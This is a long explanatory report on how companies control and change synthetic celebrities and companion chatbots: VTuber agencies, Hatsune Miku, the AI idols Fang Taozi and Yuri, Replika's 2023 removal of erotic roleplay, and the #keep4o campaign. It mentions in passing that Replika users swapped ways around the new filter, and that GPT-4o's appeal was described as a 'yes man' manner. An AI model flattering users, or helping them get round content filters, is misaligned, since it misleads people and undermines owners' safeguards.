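# Corporate control over the personality of synthetic celebrities with real fanbases

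## What is a synthetic celebrity, and what can its owner change?

A synthetic celebrity is a public persona that has real fans and an owner, and is not a real person appearing as themselves. The owner, usually a company, decides how the character looks, speaks and behaves, and can stop its activity altogether. Japanese virtual idols and VTubers (streamers who appear as animated avatars) are the best-known examples. Since about 2025 companies have also launched performers whose face, voice and sometimes words come from generative AI.

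One example is Fang Taozi (方桃子), the heroine of *The Girl Who Was Laid Off*, a Chinese drama in very short episodes. A small team made it with AI video tools and released it on 12 June 2026 on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Two days later the team opened an account in the character's name and began posting first-person clips of cooking, exercise and flower shopping, according to *“戴了一天很舒服”，没有眼睛的AI演员代言美瞳被罚6.8万* (2026), a report on the Phoenix news site 凤凰网. By early August the drama had 200 million views and the account had more than 400,000 followers, according to Li's *Rise of AI performers triggers concerns about human actors* (2026). The list price for an advertising video of over a minute with the character was then 258,000 yuan (about $36,000), more than some human influencers with ten million followers charge, according to *出道30天吸粉40万，AI短剧女主方桃子爆火* (2026) in the Chinese business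 daily 每日经济新闻. The first such advertisement, for contact lenses, was taken down after viewers pointed out that Fang Taozi has no eyes. The account continued, and had 556,000 followers in mid-November, according to 紫牛新闻's *AI演员方桃子接美瞳广告争议有后续* (2026).

Lingua Sinica's *The Problem With Peach* traced the character to one company, Guangzhou My Film & TV Media, in which the director Fang Fei, a former model, holds 75 per cent and an influencer-marketing company the rest. Fang Fei gave the character freckles, dark circles under the eyes and patchy foundation around the nose to set the face apart from the interchangeable ones in other AI dramas. In August the company registered copyright in the character. In September it said it had turned down all commercial work to concentrate on the videos, according to 封面新闻's *AI演员方桃子出道30天吸粉40万* (2026). No actress plays the character, so none had a say in these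 decisions. The cultural critic Shi Wenxue, whom Li cites, counts this among the attractions, because such an idol cannot cause a scandal or break character, and its makers can adjust the persona to what audiences want. They can also adjust it to save money or avoid legal trouble, whether or not the audience likes the change.

### Four kinds of persona

How much an owner can change, and how easily, depends on where the character's behaviour comes from.

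A VTuber is a character played live by a performer, whom Japanese fans call the *nakanohito* ("the person inside"), while motion-capture equipment transfers the performer's movements to an avatar. Some performers work alone and own their characters, but many of the most popular work for an agency, which often owns the character. The agency then controls the character through its rights in the name and design, the performer's contract, the channels with their archive of past streams, and the licences it sells for merchandise and collaborations. The jokes, the taste in games and the way of talking to viewers are mostly the performer's own, so the agency cannot change them by editing a file. It can end the contract or set rules about what the performer may say.

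An agency and a performer can also divide control. In March 2026 COVER, the Japanese agency that runs the VTuber group hololive, invested in NERD Inc., the company behind the personal office of hololive singer Suisei Hoshimachi. According to Japan IR's *COVER Corporation* (2026), under the agreement NERD manages Hoshimachi, whose work shifts towards solo streaming and music, but she still appears in hololive's group activities.

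Hatsune Miku is a singing-software character released in 2007 by Crypton Future Media, a music technology company in Sapporo. Crypton Future Media's *whats miku* explains that the user types in lyrics and a melody, and the program sings them in a voice built from that of the actress Saki Fujita. The official profile in Crypton Future Media's *Who is Hatsune Miku?* gives little more than an age (16), a height and weight, favourite genres, a favourite tempo and a best vocal range. Users wrote the songs and most of the personality. Crypton exercises control through the rights in the name and design, the software, the official accounts and concerts, and the licences, including a Creative Commons licence that has let anyone reuse the original illustrations non-commercially since 2012. The character doesn't depend on a live performer who could leave, and songwriters run the program on their own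 computers, so Crypton has less power over what Miku sings than any other owner in this field has over its character.

Yuri (尤栗) is a character performed by software instead of a person. Zhao Hanqing runs the studio that released the first Yuri music video in June 2025. On 11 September 2026 the character headlined a concert in Shanghai, appearing mostly as video on a screen 100 metres wide, with human musicians on stage. *出错是生命的特征* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), put the invited audience at 4,000 to 5,000. The core team has nine people. In 网易's interview *专访赵汗青* (2026), Zhao said that, apart from checking for sensitive content, the team no longer intervenes in at least 80 per cent of what Yuri says in public. An hour before the concert, the team found the ending abrupt, asked the model how to close, and used its reply, a short speech saying that an AI could go on singing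 for ever but that the most precious thing about humans is that they are finite.

Fang Taozi is the same kind of celebrity but is closer to an animated film character, because a writer-director shapes the character and AI generates the images, sometimes after more than ten attempts at one shot. Each character's owner holds the character rights, accounts, archive and brand licences, and chooses the AI models. Yuri's owner also sets the instructions, filters and stored memory that shape what the character says. Neither character has a performer who could refuse a change, resign, or tell fans what happened.

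The fourth kind is the chatbot character in a companion app, a service that offers each user a continuing personal relationship with an AI character. Replika, which the company Luka launched in 2017, is the best-known example. Each user talks to a separate version, so these characters are not celebrities in the ordinary sense. This report includes them because their owners have changed them and shut them down, and users have reacted in public. The owner controls everything Yuri's studio controls, plus each user's account, subscription and conversation history.

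### What a new model, prompt or filter does

An AI character's manner comes from several pieces of software, and the owner can replace any one of them without changing the character's name or face.

- The model is the program that generates the text. It acquired its habits of phrasing in training, so a newer model with the same instructions may be wordier or less funny.
- The system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the owner places ahead of every conversation and that users normally cannot see. If the owner deletes the line that asks for teasing, most of the teasing stops with the next reply.
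- A filter is a separate check on what users write or what the model produces. A stricter one can put a stock refusal where a flirtatious answer used to appear, even though the model behind it is the same.
- Memory is the stored record of earlier exchanges, which the software feeds back to the model. If the owner deletes or shortens that record, a character will address a user of three years as a newcomer.

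The same is true of pictures and sound. The Shanghai concert included year-old footage of Yuri dancing, and the movements look clumsy because the video models of 2025 were weaker.

Zhao told 虎嗅网 that each new version of the underlying model directly affects what Yuri can do, but that the team can keep Yuri's temperament steady. He is describing his own product, and fans can't easily check the claim because they see neither the prompt nor the model version. An owner who rents a model may also have less control, because the supplier can alter or withdraw it. Fang Taozi's team, for example, reportedly relied on LibTV, an outside AI video service.

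### Retuning, retirement and making money from attachment

Retuning means changing how a persona behaves, through a new model, filter, prompt, script or performer, while keeping its name. The change need not be intentional. An owner who switches to a cheaper model has retuned the character if it loses its sense of humour, even if the owner never considered that. Ordinary storytelling doesn't count, so Fang Taozi's writers could have her leave her boyfriend without retuning her. Making her suddenly speak like a corporate spokeswoman would clearly be retuning. Many changes fall between these examples, and fans and owners will not always agree on which ones count.

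Retirement means ending a persona's activity. VTuber fans distinguish a graduation, which the agency announces in advance and usually marks with a farewell stream, from a termination, which the agency imposes. The performer normally keeps working and may return under a new persona, which fans call reincarnation. A character with no performer cannot return this way, and it can end without any announcement. According to 虎嗅网, a realistic AI idol generally lasts only as long as the project that produced it.

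Making money from attachment covers any income that depends on fans caring about the persona, including subscriptions, gifts during live streams, concert tickets, merchandise and the fees that brands pay to reach the fans. Human celebrities earn money in all these ways and few people object, but with a synthetic celebrity, one company can both write the character's affectionate words and set the price of the goods. The three acts also overlap, since an owner may retune a character to sell more, or retire one that has stopped selling.

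### Parasocial attachment

Parasocial attachment is a one-sided bond with a public figure who does not know the fan individually. Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl introduced the idea in 1956, writing about radio and television performers, and it applies easily to synthetic celebrities. Fans of Fang Taozi make video edits and copy the character's hair and make-up. They also follow the romance with the on-screen boyfriend, Zhou Yiheng, whose own account has about 130,000 followers, according to Malay Mail (2026). In the clips the character asks viewers whether they have exercised today. 紫牛新闻's *AI演员火过内娱待爆艺人，真正面临危机的不是演员而是偶像* (2026) includes comments on the clips from a viewer who follows no human stars but wanted to follow this one, and from others who found it creepy to feel anything sincere for an AI image. The videos carry an AI label, so fans can apparently become attached without being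 fooled.

Fans of a synthetic celebrity all bond with the same character, which cannot tell one viewer from another. If it asks about exercise, everyone gets the same question. A companion app stores what each user has told it and answers that user individually, often every day and about private things, so the word "parasocial" only partly fits. If a celebrity's manner changes, thousands of fans see it at once, compare old recordings and complain together. When a companion changes, each user notices alone and may lose a shared history that no one else ever saw.

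Some owners already operate between the celebrity and companion businesses. A VTuber can answer a single viewer by name during a stream. Yuri's studio keeps the character's personality consistent by consulting a record of everything in the character's career, including fans' comments. That record had reached nearly two million Chinese characters by June 2026. The comics platform Kuaikan has used Yuri as the voice and entry point for a line of interactive comics with AI companions, which brings a celebrity's audience close to the companion business.

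### The size of the field

VTuber agencies publish the firmest figures. COVER had 84 active VTubers at the end of March 2026, with about 95 million YouTube subscriptions between them, according to Envalith's *COVER Corporation*. The number of fans is smaller, because one person can hold many subscriptions. The company's president, Motoaki Tanigo, reported revenue of about 49.3 billion yen for the year to March, up 13.7 per cent but below the company's forecast, in logmi Finance's *Full-Year Results for FY2026/3 and Future Management Policies*. Its rival ANYCOLOR, which runs the group Nijisanji, had revenue of 55.7 billion yen in the year to April, with 179 VTubers and 2.03 million registered customer accounts, according to Quartr's *ANYCOLOR (5032) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Together the two companies took in 105 billion yen, or roughly 400 million yen per VTuber. COVER's revenue has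 since fallen, by 3.6 per cent in the half-year to September, according to Quartr's *COVER (5253) investor relations material*.

AI performers are a much smaller business so far. Zhao told 红星新闻's *蓉城青年说｜打造全国首个获身份认证的AI虚拟偶像后，这个团队为何布局成都？* (2026) that Yuri's studio has 1.1 million followers across all platforms and that the first video has had more than 12 million plays. Lingua Sinica counted more than 220,000 AI dramas in China in the first half of 2026, and nine in ten failed to find an audience. Qin Lingyue, an AI actor whom a production company launched with some fanfare in March, still had fewer than 10,000 followers on the social network Weibo four months later.

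The sources of income also differ. Merchandise sales to fans drove most of ANYCOLOR's growth. For realistic AI idols, 虎嗅网 found that brands supply most of the income and that audiences show little willingness to pay for the character itself. A fan who dislikes what an owner has done to Yuri or Fang Taozi has therefore usually not bought anything they could complain about.

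## Who owns the persona, and what can the performer take away?

Fans of a synthetic celebrity usually own no part of the persona. It consists of a drawing, a moving model, a name, a voice, a set of accounts and a way of behaving, and different people can hold the rights to each. If a hidden human performs the character, that person's contract largely determines which parts the agency keeps when the two separate.

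### The rights in a persona

Under Japanese law, an artist who draws or models a VTuber's avatar holds the copyright in that work until they transfer it, according to Monolith Law Office's *A Complete Guide to VTuber Copyrights*. An agency or VTuber who wants full control has to buy the copyright, sometimes for more than double the original commission. The common alternative is a licence, which lets the VTuber use the avatar but not sue an impersonator or someone selling unauthorised merchandise.

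Much of what fans recognise in a character falls outside copyright. Lyu writes in *Discussion on the Possibility of Virtual Characters Being Regarded as Legal Persons* that courts tend not to treat a name as protectable expression, and that an accent may lack enough originality. In a 2014 talk, *ピアプロ・キャラクター・ライセンスのできるまで*, Hishiyama, a legal officer at Hatsune Miku's owner, Crypton, said that Japanese law has no general "character right" and that copyright does not cover an idea until someone gives it concrete form. An agency can therefore stop a rival from copying an avatar, but it cannot own a personality trait such as a dry sense of humour.

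Trade marks protect names and logos for the goods and services the owner registers. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, has published a case study on how Crypton protects Miku abroad. Registration matters there because the character's concert series has visited 68 cities in 30 countries. Lyu writes that owners in China generally rely on trade marks and designs, though Fang Taozi's company also registered copyright.

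Contracts cover what these laws leave out. An agency can require a performer to give up the character when they leave and to keep quiet about having played it. Fans are not parties to the contract and usually don't see it.

The performer also has rights as a person. Japan's Copyright Act lets performers seek an injunction when someone infringes their rights in a performance. Celebrities can also control the commercial use of their own name and likeness, known as the right of publicity. This right belongs to people, and Japan's Supreme Court refused in 2004 to extend it to racehorses whose names appeared in a video game. A VTuber performer doesn't show fans their real name or face, so the main thing left to protect is their voice, which may be hard. In the United States, the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage were among a group who sued the AI company Lovo for training its voice generator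 on their recordings without proper permission. A judge paused the case in May 2026 because Lovo had filed for bankruptcy with about $245,000 in assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026).

Agencies do enforce some of these personal rights on performers' behalf. In November 2026 ANYCOLOR, which runs Nijisanji, announced a settlement with a poster who had violated a performer's rights online. A court had ordered disclosure of the poster's identity, and the poster accepted a debt of one million yen, according to GameBusiness.jp's *ANYCOLOR、にじさんじ所属ライバーへの権利侵害で示談成立* (2026). In a similar hololive case, the offender was a minor whose parents agreed to pay damages and supervise the child, according to 茶っプリン (2026), in *ホロライブ、所属VTuberへの権利侵害で示談成立*. COVER, hololive's owner, said it would treat the case like any other because the performer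 had still been hurt.

These rights all belong to someone who made or bought something, signed a contract, or has their own voice or reputation at stake. Attachment to a character, however strong, does not give a fan any of them.

### When the agency keeps the character

At hololive, as at most large agencies, a departing performer leaves behind the name, avatar and channel but keeps the voice, manner and skills. Fans can therefore often recognise the performer's new persona, known as a "reincarnation", within minutes. The agency can hardly use the old character because audiences have generally not accepted a replacement performer, so it retires the persona.

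The best evidence on what performers lose when they leave a persona is Wei's *Understanding the Consequences of VTuber Reincarnation* (2026). Wei selected 12 performers who had left a persona with at least 200,000 followers and returned under a new one. Seven had been at hololive, four at Nijisanji and one elsewhere. Performers rarely confirm a reincarnation in public, so Wei identified them through fan forums in three languages and hints from the performers and their friends. Wei did not publish the new identities.

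The data cover 728,604 YouTube livestreams by 1,972 VTubers and more than 4.5 billion chat messages, donations and membership records. For each case, Wei compared the old persona's last 30 days with the new persona's first 30, extending either period if it had fewer than 20 streams. A "payer" was anyone who spent money on the VTuber in that time, and an "active viewer" was anyone who took part in at least two streams without spending money.

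On average the performers had 33 per cent fewer chat messages, 43 per cent fewer viewers and 76 per cent fewer payers after returning. Two of them slightly exceeded their old chat volume, but all 12 lost payers. Only 13 per cent of the original payers paid again, and 61 per cent did not appear in the new channel at all. Those who did follow made up 41 per cent of the new channel's payers and supplied 58.5 per cent of its income.

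Some fans may not have known where to go. About half of the paying fans who eventually followed came to the first stream, and 14 per cent had still not arrived after ten streams. An agency that forbids a performer to mention the old persona probably adds to the loss of fans.

The agency recovers part of the audience through its other VTubers. Wei tracked the payers and active viewers who did not follow the performer to see whether they had become active fans of anyone else.

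| Where the lost supporters went | Payers | Active viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Another VTuber at the same agency | 20.4% | 37.6% |
| A VTuber at a different agency | 11.3% | 15.1% |
| An independent VTuber | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| No new VTuber | 65.0% | 43.2% |

People in the last row mostly withdrew, even though they could have kept watching VTubers they already liked. Payers in that group watched about half as many streams as before, and the great majority stopped spending on VTubers. Agencies can also lose stock market value. Wei links the departure of Gawr Gura, the most-followed VTuber, with a 10 per cent swing in COVER's share price.

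Viewers lose the character, and many of them mourn it. They sometimes fall out with one another over whether to follow the performer. Wei ran the chat through OpenAI's moderation software and found that the share of harassing messages rose by 68 per cent on average. Of the users who sent them, 37 per cent had harassed the old persona and 41 per cent had watched it without harassing it. Wei also read a sample of 1,200 harassing messages. About 31 per cent concerned the reincarnation, including 10.7 per cent that blamed the performer for abandoning the old character, and the rest were ordinary abuse. Because total chat fell by a third, the number of harassing messages probably rose far less than their share.

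The figures for lost income may be too high, because a VTuber's last month often includes farewell streams, which attract unusually high spending, and a new channel may not be able to sell memberships straight away. Wei had no industry-wide baseline and could not identify fans who switched to another account. The sample also leaves out performers who never returned. More importantly for the question of ownership, it has no comparison group of performers who left an agency and kept their character.

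### When the performer keeps the character

VShojo, a US agency, did give performers the rights to their characters, and called itself "talent-first". On 21 July 2025 its most popular performer, Ironmouse, announced in a video that she was leaving. She said the agency had misled her for months and owed her "a significant amount of funds", according to Tubefilter's *Ironmouse exits VShojo, alleges missing “significant” revenue and a $500k donation* (2025). She said it also owed the Immune Deficiency Foundation more than half a million dollars from a marathon stream in 2024. Ironmouse has an immune disorder, and the foundation had helped her when she was very ill. She was taking legal action, and her attorney had told her to wait before saying more.

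Twelve of the 13 VTubers on VShojo's website had left within three days, according to Aftermath's *Ironmouse Raises $1 Million For Immune Deficiency Foundation After Leaving Vtuber Agency*. Kson, another of its stars, said the agency owed her a significant amount too. Freelancers also came forward, including a composer who said invoices worth thousands of dollars had sometimes gone unpaid for months.

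The chief executive, Justin Ignacio, closed the company on 24 July. Iikura-Gross, in *VShojo Releases Statement Following Talent Exodus*, printed his announcement in full. "VShojo has failed, and I've mismanaged the company", he wrote. It had raised about $11 million and spent it on generous revenue splits, debuts, concerts and staff, but had never earned enough to sustain that spending. He admitted that, while he looked for new investors, the company had also spent money raised by a performer, which he "later learned was intended for a charitable initiative". Kotaku quoted a rebuttal pointing out that Ignacio had personally congratulated Ironmouse on finishing the fundraiser and had reposted a message saying that half the money would go to charity. Ignacio apologised in his statement but gave no plan for paying the performers or the foundation. Apricot the Lich, the last VTuber to leave,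 said the company had announced its closure before she could finish terminating her contract.

Because VShojo's performers owned their characters, they could leave within days and carry on under the same names. Ironmouse opened a new fundraiser that paid the foundation directly. It passed $500,000 in a day and had reached nearly $1.2 million by the time Aftermath reported on it. Sympathy and publicity helped, so the total doesn't show how much support performers normally keep when they leave. Still, her fans did not have to search forums to find her. If VShojo had owned the characters, they would have been assets of a company with unpaid debts.

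Owning the character did not protect the performers' money, because their income still passed through the agency. Performers who want to secure both need a contract that also specifies who collects the revenue and where charity donations are held.

Agencies have a reasonable argument for keeping the character, because they pay for the model, the debut and the concerts and recover the cost largely from merchandise. Goods and digital content bring in about 68 per cent of ANYCOLOR's revenue, according to わたげーニュース's *ホリプロ「ねくすとぴあ」が年内終了！新人デビュー4か月で幕* (2026). VShojo's failure is weak evidence for the argument, because Ignacio blamed his own management and described several kinds of generous spending besides giving up the character rights.

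An agency can also hand characters over to their performers when it closes a project. On 1 December 2026 Horipro, an established Japanese talent agency, announced that it would close its VTuber project Nextopia on 31 December. It plans to transfer the character rights, YouTube channels and social media accounts to the performers, all of whom intend to continue independently. わたげーニュース contrasts this with the frequent cases in which a VTuber loses both name and appearance. In a crowdfunding campaign that began in September 2025, 108 people gave just over four million yen, an average of about 37,400 yen each, for new costumes and artwork for seven of the performers. The transfer will let those characters keep using them.

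### When the public may create with the character

Crypton gives the public permission in advance to make things with Hatsune Miku because, as Hishiyama's talk explains, users built up the character by adding to one another's work. One person wrote a song, another drew a picture, and someone else combined them in a video or animated them with a 3D model made by a fourth. Crypton's founder, Hiroyuki Itoh, called this "a chain reaction of creativity" in a talk described in Waseda University's *Everyone can become a creator with Hatsune Miku*.

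Japanese rights holders had mostly tolerated fan works without authorising them. Hishiyama argued that it would be insincere for Crypton to do the same, because Miku more or less existed through such works. Asking permission for each song or drawing was impractical, so the company wrote a general licence.

Creators can now choose between two licences for the character. The Piapro Character License, published in 2009, is written for Japanese law and fan culture. It allows anyone to make and share their own works featuring Miku and to use the name in titles. They may not charge for these works, damage the reputation of the character or of other creators, or simply reproduce the official picture. Hobbyists who want to cover the cost of materials at a fan market can apply through a separate scheme. Any use by a company counts as commercial and needs an ordinary contract.

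Crypton also added a Creative Commons licence for people outside Japan. Unlike the Piapro licence, it allows exact copying of the official illustrations if the user credits the company, according to Crypton Future Media's *For Creators*. Crypton prohibits adaptations that harm its honour or reputation, such as those in extremely violent or sexual contexts.

Neither licence covers the singing voice, which comes with the software under its own terms. Under those terms, as Hishiyama described them in 2014, buyers could use the voice commercially but needed further permission to sell a product under Miku's name or to use the voice in footage of a person or character singing. Crypton keeps the merchandising business for itself and generally bases the goods on work by creators who have become popular online.

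Crypton Future Media also claims more by contract than copyright would give it. Its contract for the Hatsune Miku NT software defines the character to include the look, name, voice and movements by which people recognise Miku, and concepts derived from them. It describes the character, voice library, editor and synthesised singing together as Crypton's intellectual property and brand. The definition binds only people who accept the contract, so it does not turn an abstract idea into property that Crypton could enforce against everyone else.

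The licences still leave fans better off than informal tolerance would. The standard Creative Commons text makes the permission perpetual, so Crypton could offer the illustrations on different terms but could not withdraw the rights from people who already rely on them. Hishiyama also noticed that an owner with published rules has to explain a refusal in a way that fits them, whereas an owner that permits nothing can refuse without giving reasons. This slightly limits Crypton's power over how people use Miku, but it gives nobody a say in what Crypton does with the character.

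### Are fans co-authors?

Fans write songs, draw pictures, subtitle streams and invent stories that other fans come to treat as part of a character's history. Owners sometimes adopt these contributions. *Managing Anime Employees in the Virtual Office* (Finan, 2025) describes how the hololive VTuber Oozora Subaru became known for an impression of Donald Duck. Fans drew duck characters in response, and a duck became an official mascot. Finan compares this to the "labor of love" in Japanese idol fandom and argues that hololive's playful videos about its own office obscure some of the inequity in that work.

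Fans have a weak legal claim to co-authorship of a character. Under Japanese law, a joint work is created by people together and has parts that cannot be used separately. A fan who draws Miku instead makes a new work based on an older one. If the owner allowed the drawing, the fan holds copyright in whatever it adds, and Crypton tells users that they need the fan artist's permission to reuse it. The same applies to a song or a translation. But the fan gains no share in the character, and nobody owns the idea of turning Subaru into a duck. A fan without permission may be infringing copyright, although Imamura and Mimler (2025) found in *Intellectual Property and the Japanese Media Mix* that Japanese game publishers are often reluctant to take legal action against fans.

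Owners answer the moral claim in different ways. Hishiyama nearly conceded it for Miku. Pictoria (2023), which owns the NEN STUDIO characters, also permits derivative works, but its guidelines begin by stating that the company "holds all rights" and can change the rules without notice. New terms could therefore forbid fans from drawing characters they have drawn for years.

Fans' moral claim to a persona is strongest where the public supplied most of the character and the owner supplied little, as with Miku. A VTuber's performer has a better claim than any fan, but at most agencies the performer doesn't own the persona either. Shared ownership would also need a way to decide who speaks for the fans. In Wei's cases, some fans followed the performer, some left, and some turned on those who had followed.

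A narrower claim is easier to defend, namely that fans should keep the rights in what they make, receive credit when an owner adopts it, and have some assurance that permission will last. Even these protections would do little for fans of an AI character such as Yuri, whose studio consults fan comments to keep the character's personality consistent. Most comments are too short to be protected by copyright, so these fans can help shape a character without gaining any rights.

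## What happens when a firm changes a persona's personality?

When an owner changes a persona's personality but keeps its name and face, followers can feel that somebody else has taken its place. This happened in February 2023, when Luka changed the characters in its companion app, Replika. Researchers have studied that episode more closely than any other, so the best evidence on personality changes concerns private companions, and only part of it applies to celebrities.

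### Replika in 2023

Chatting with a Replika was free, but Luka charged $19.99 a month, or $299.99 for life, for extras such as voice calls and choosing the character's role (friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor). Subscribers could also flirt and exchange sexual messages with the character, a feature known as erotic roleplay. Roughly half of all users had a romantic relationship with their Replika, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo et al., 2024).

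On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data immediately, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue. The company tightened its age checks and, without telling users, removed erotic roleplay in every country. A character that used to join in erotic roleplay now answered "let's change the subject".

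Users went to Reddit and Discord to ask what had happened and whether it would last. Some described heartbreak or sexual rejection, others wrote that they were in crisis, and forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Users on the free plan, who had never had access to erotic roleplay, also complained that their Replika's personality had changed. Luka may also have adjusted its filters several times afterwards, so a user who noticed another change in late February could not tell whether the company intended it.

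On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let users switch back to the earlier version of their character, but only if they had signed up before 1 February. The Italian authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025, and the app was still banned in Italy in September 2026, according to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), a report in Harvard's university newspaper.

The authority had a strong reason to act, because children were apparently using a product that sent sexual messages. But its order concerned Italians' data and access by minors, and Luka chose to apply the change to adults everywhere. The company may have had other reasons, since Replika has gone through several versions in response to concerns about sexual and emotional violence. *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans*, a legal and ethical study, accepts those changes without question and objects only that frequent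 updates also wiped out characters' existing personalities without explanation. Separating the safety changes from changes to personality is sensible, but Luka would have found it hard to do, because for a user who thought of the character as a wife or boyfriend, the flirting was a large part of the personality.

### Why users felt that someone had gone

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the reaction to identity discontinuity, the perception that a persona is no longer the same individual after a change. The idea comes from psychological research on people, which found that a change in someone's moral character or personality makes them seem like a different person more than a change in their memories or desires does. Families of people with neurodegenerative diseases show the same pattern. If people judge AI characters in a similar way, a companion that keeps its face and name but turns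 cold should seem like a different individual.

To measure how much users had to lose, the team first asked 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit to rate eight relationships for closeness, support and satisfaction. The list ranged from a stranger to a close relative and included a brand, an app and the user's Replika. On all three measures, Replika scored higher than everything else on the list, including a close friend, except the close relative. These users may be unusual, because they also felt about as close to apps and brands as to their colleagues and acquaintances.

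Another 120 users, whom Replika's chief executive helped to recruit through the company's official forums, imagined that each of seven things had ceased to exist. They rated how much they would mourn each loss on a 100-point scale, giving their Replika 64, a favourite brand 47 and a pet 75. They expected to be as disappointed at losing a favourite app as at losing their Replika (about 75 points each) but to mourn the Replika more, which suggests that they were thinking of something besides the inconvenience. These ratings are predictions, made by people loyal enough to read the company's own forums.

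De Freitas and colleagues studied how people reacted to a real change by collecting 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Replika forums in January and February 2023. They used language software to label each post as positive, negative or neutral, and by its main emotion. Users wrote about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before the update, and about 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day after it.

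Total posting had roughly quadrupled, so the share of negative posts is a fairer measure than the count. That share rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022 and by four around a different Replika update in June 2023. The rise differs from both of these changes by more than 1.8 standard deviations of the daily figures, which is a large gap. Neither the time of year nor the usual complaints about new versions therefore explains the reaction.

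Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. Posts with terms that suggest a mental health problem rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent of all posts. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad and found that only 65 expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in the user's Replika and 40 linked it to losing the Replika altogether. Posts labelled as joyful also increased, mostly because users were being ironic, swapping ways around the filter or reminiscing.

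A forum cannot show what would have happened without the update, so the team also ran two experiments on people who used any companion app. Each participant read about an imaginary update to their own companion and answered questions about mourning, the product's value and whether the companion was still the same. After the team excluded people who turned out not to use a companion app, the first experiment had 320 participants and the second had 302. The table gives the average mourning score, again out of 100.

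| Imagined update | Mourning |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Nothing changes | 8 |
| Nothing changes, and the user may return to the old version | 16 |
| The companion turns cold and rejects the user | 51 |
| The companion turns cold, and the user may return to the old version | 39 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Nothing changes | 14 |
| The companion understands language much better | 21 |
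| The companion talks with more than 8,000 other users at once and is in love with more than 600 of them | 40 |

The option to return helped people whose companion had turned cold, by 0.44 standard deviations, but most of the harm remained. Participants who had the option still rated the cold companion at 70 on identity discontinuity, compared with 23 for an unchanged one. Offering the option when the companion had not changed had a slight negative effect, perhaps because people suspected a hidden difference.

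The second experiment shows that an improvement can also hurt users. Participants agreed that the companion with hundreds of other lovers was technically more capable than before, but they still mourned the old one. A celebrity's fans would be less shocked to find that they share the character with others, because they have always known that it performs for everyone.

De Freitas and colleagues propose that the update makes users feel that the original companion has gone, and that this feeling leads them both to mourn and to think less of the product. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In the coldness experiment, this sense of identity discontinuity accounted for about 31 points of mourning (with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 23 to 39) and about 37 points of devaluation (30 to 44). The total difference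 in mourning between the cold and the unchanged companion was about 32 points, so on this analysis nearly all of it came from the sense that the companion was no longer the same.

Participants answered the questions about identity and mourning on the same page in random order, so the data cannot establish which feeling came first. People may agree that the companion "isn't the same" because they are already sad about the change. The team also revised part of its model after seeing the results. It had expected that having the option to return would soften users' grief once they felt the loss, but the data fit better with a model in which the option made them less likely to feel the loss at all.

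Some further evidence supports the chain. In supplementary experiments, participants thought removing erotic roleplay or warmth changed the companion's identity more than removing its facial expressions did, and perceived discontinuity affected paying subscribers more strongly. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review by relationship researchers, cites a survey of real users conducted shortly after the 2023 update. Those who felt their Replika had become somebody else reported more mourning and worse mental health.

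Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies. The review found that bonds with robots and chatbots can be personally meaningful, but that the research does not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of reactions to the loss or alteration of companion AIs, likewise notes that the evidence does not establish dependence on them as a clinical disorder. People can grieve without having a disorder, so neither review makes the Replika users' distress less real, but forum posts that use words like "depressed" do not establish a clinical condition.

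### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI never gave GPT-4o, a model in its general assistant ChatGPT, a face or a life story, but many users liked its warm manner and came to regard it as a friend or partner. Because they all used the same model, they lost it on the same day and could protest together, which makes this case closer to a fandom than the Replika case.

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT on 6–7 August 2025 and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. The company presented GPT-5 as its most advanced model. Within hours, thousands of people posted petitions and testimonials under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that one student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

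Altman at first described the resistance as a wish for a "yes man" and warned against unhealthy reliance on AI for psychological support. According to Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, he then conceded that OpenAI had been wrong to withdraw models so suddenly when people depended on them for work. Within days he promised to keep GPT-4o for paying customers, but free users did not get it back.

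The reprieve lasted six months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so even that share could mean several hundred thousand people. Shortly before the removal, protesters flooded the live chat of a podcast on which Altman was a guest, and a host told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in. Altman said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept" and that the company had to worry about them more (Fortune, 2026).

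Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from X, covering 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and checked it for ten themes, and they almost always agreed. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed an emotional bond with the model and 13 per cent described practical dependence on it, for example in a creative business, with the 6 per cent that expressed both counted in each figure. None of the ten themes applied to 59 per cent of the posts.

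Lai also tested whether users were angrier about the loss itself or about having no choice. Software searched each post for phrases about lost choice, scored their strength from 0 to 3, and checked whether the same post used the language of rights or of friendship and grief. Lai concludes that the forced removal was a key catalyst in turning private complaints into a collective protest about rights. This is plausible, and some customers did write that they had paid to choose their model. But a complaint about having no choice is already close to a complaint about rights, so finding both kinds of phrase in the same post is weak evidence that one led to the other.

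The posts also came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, and some of those accounts may be automated. People posting to an audience under a campaign hashtag have reason to dramatise. The posts can show how the campaigners argued, but not how the typical ChatGPT user felt.

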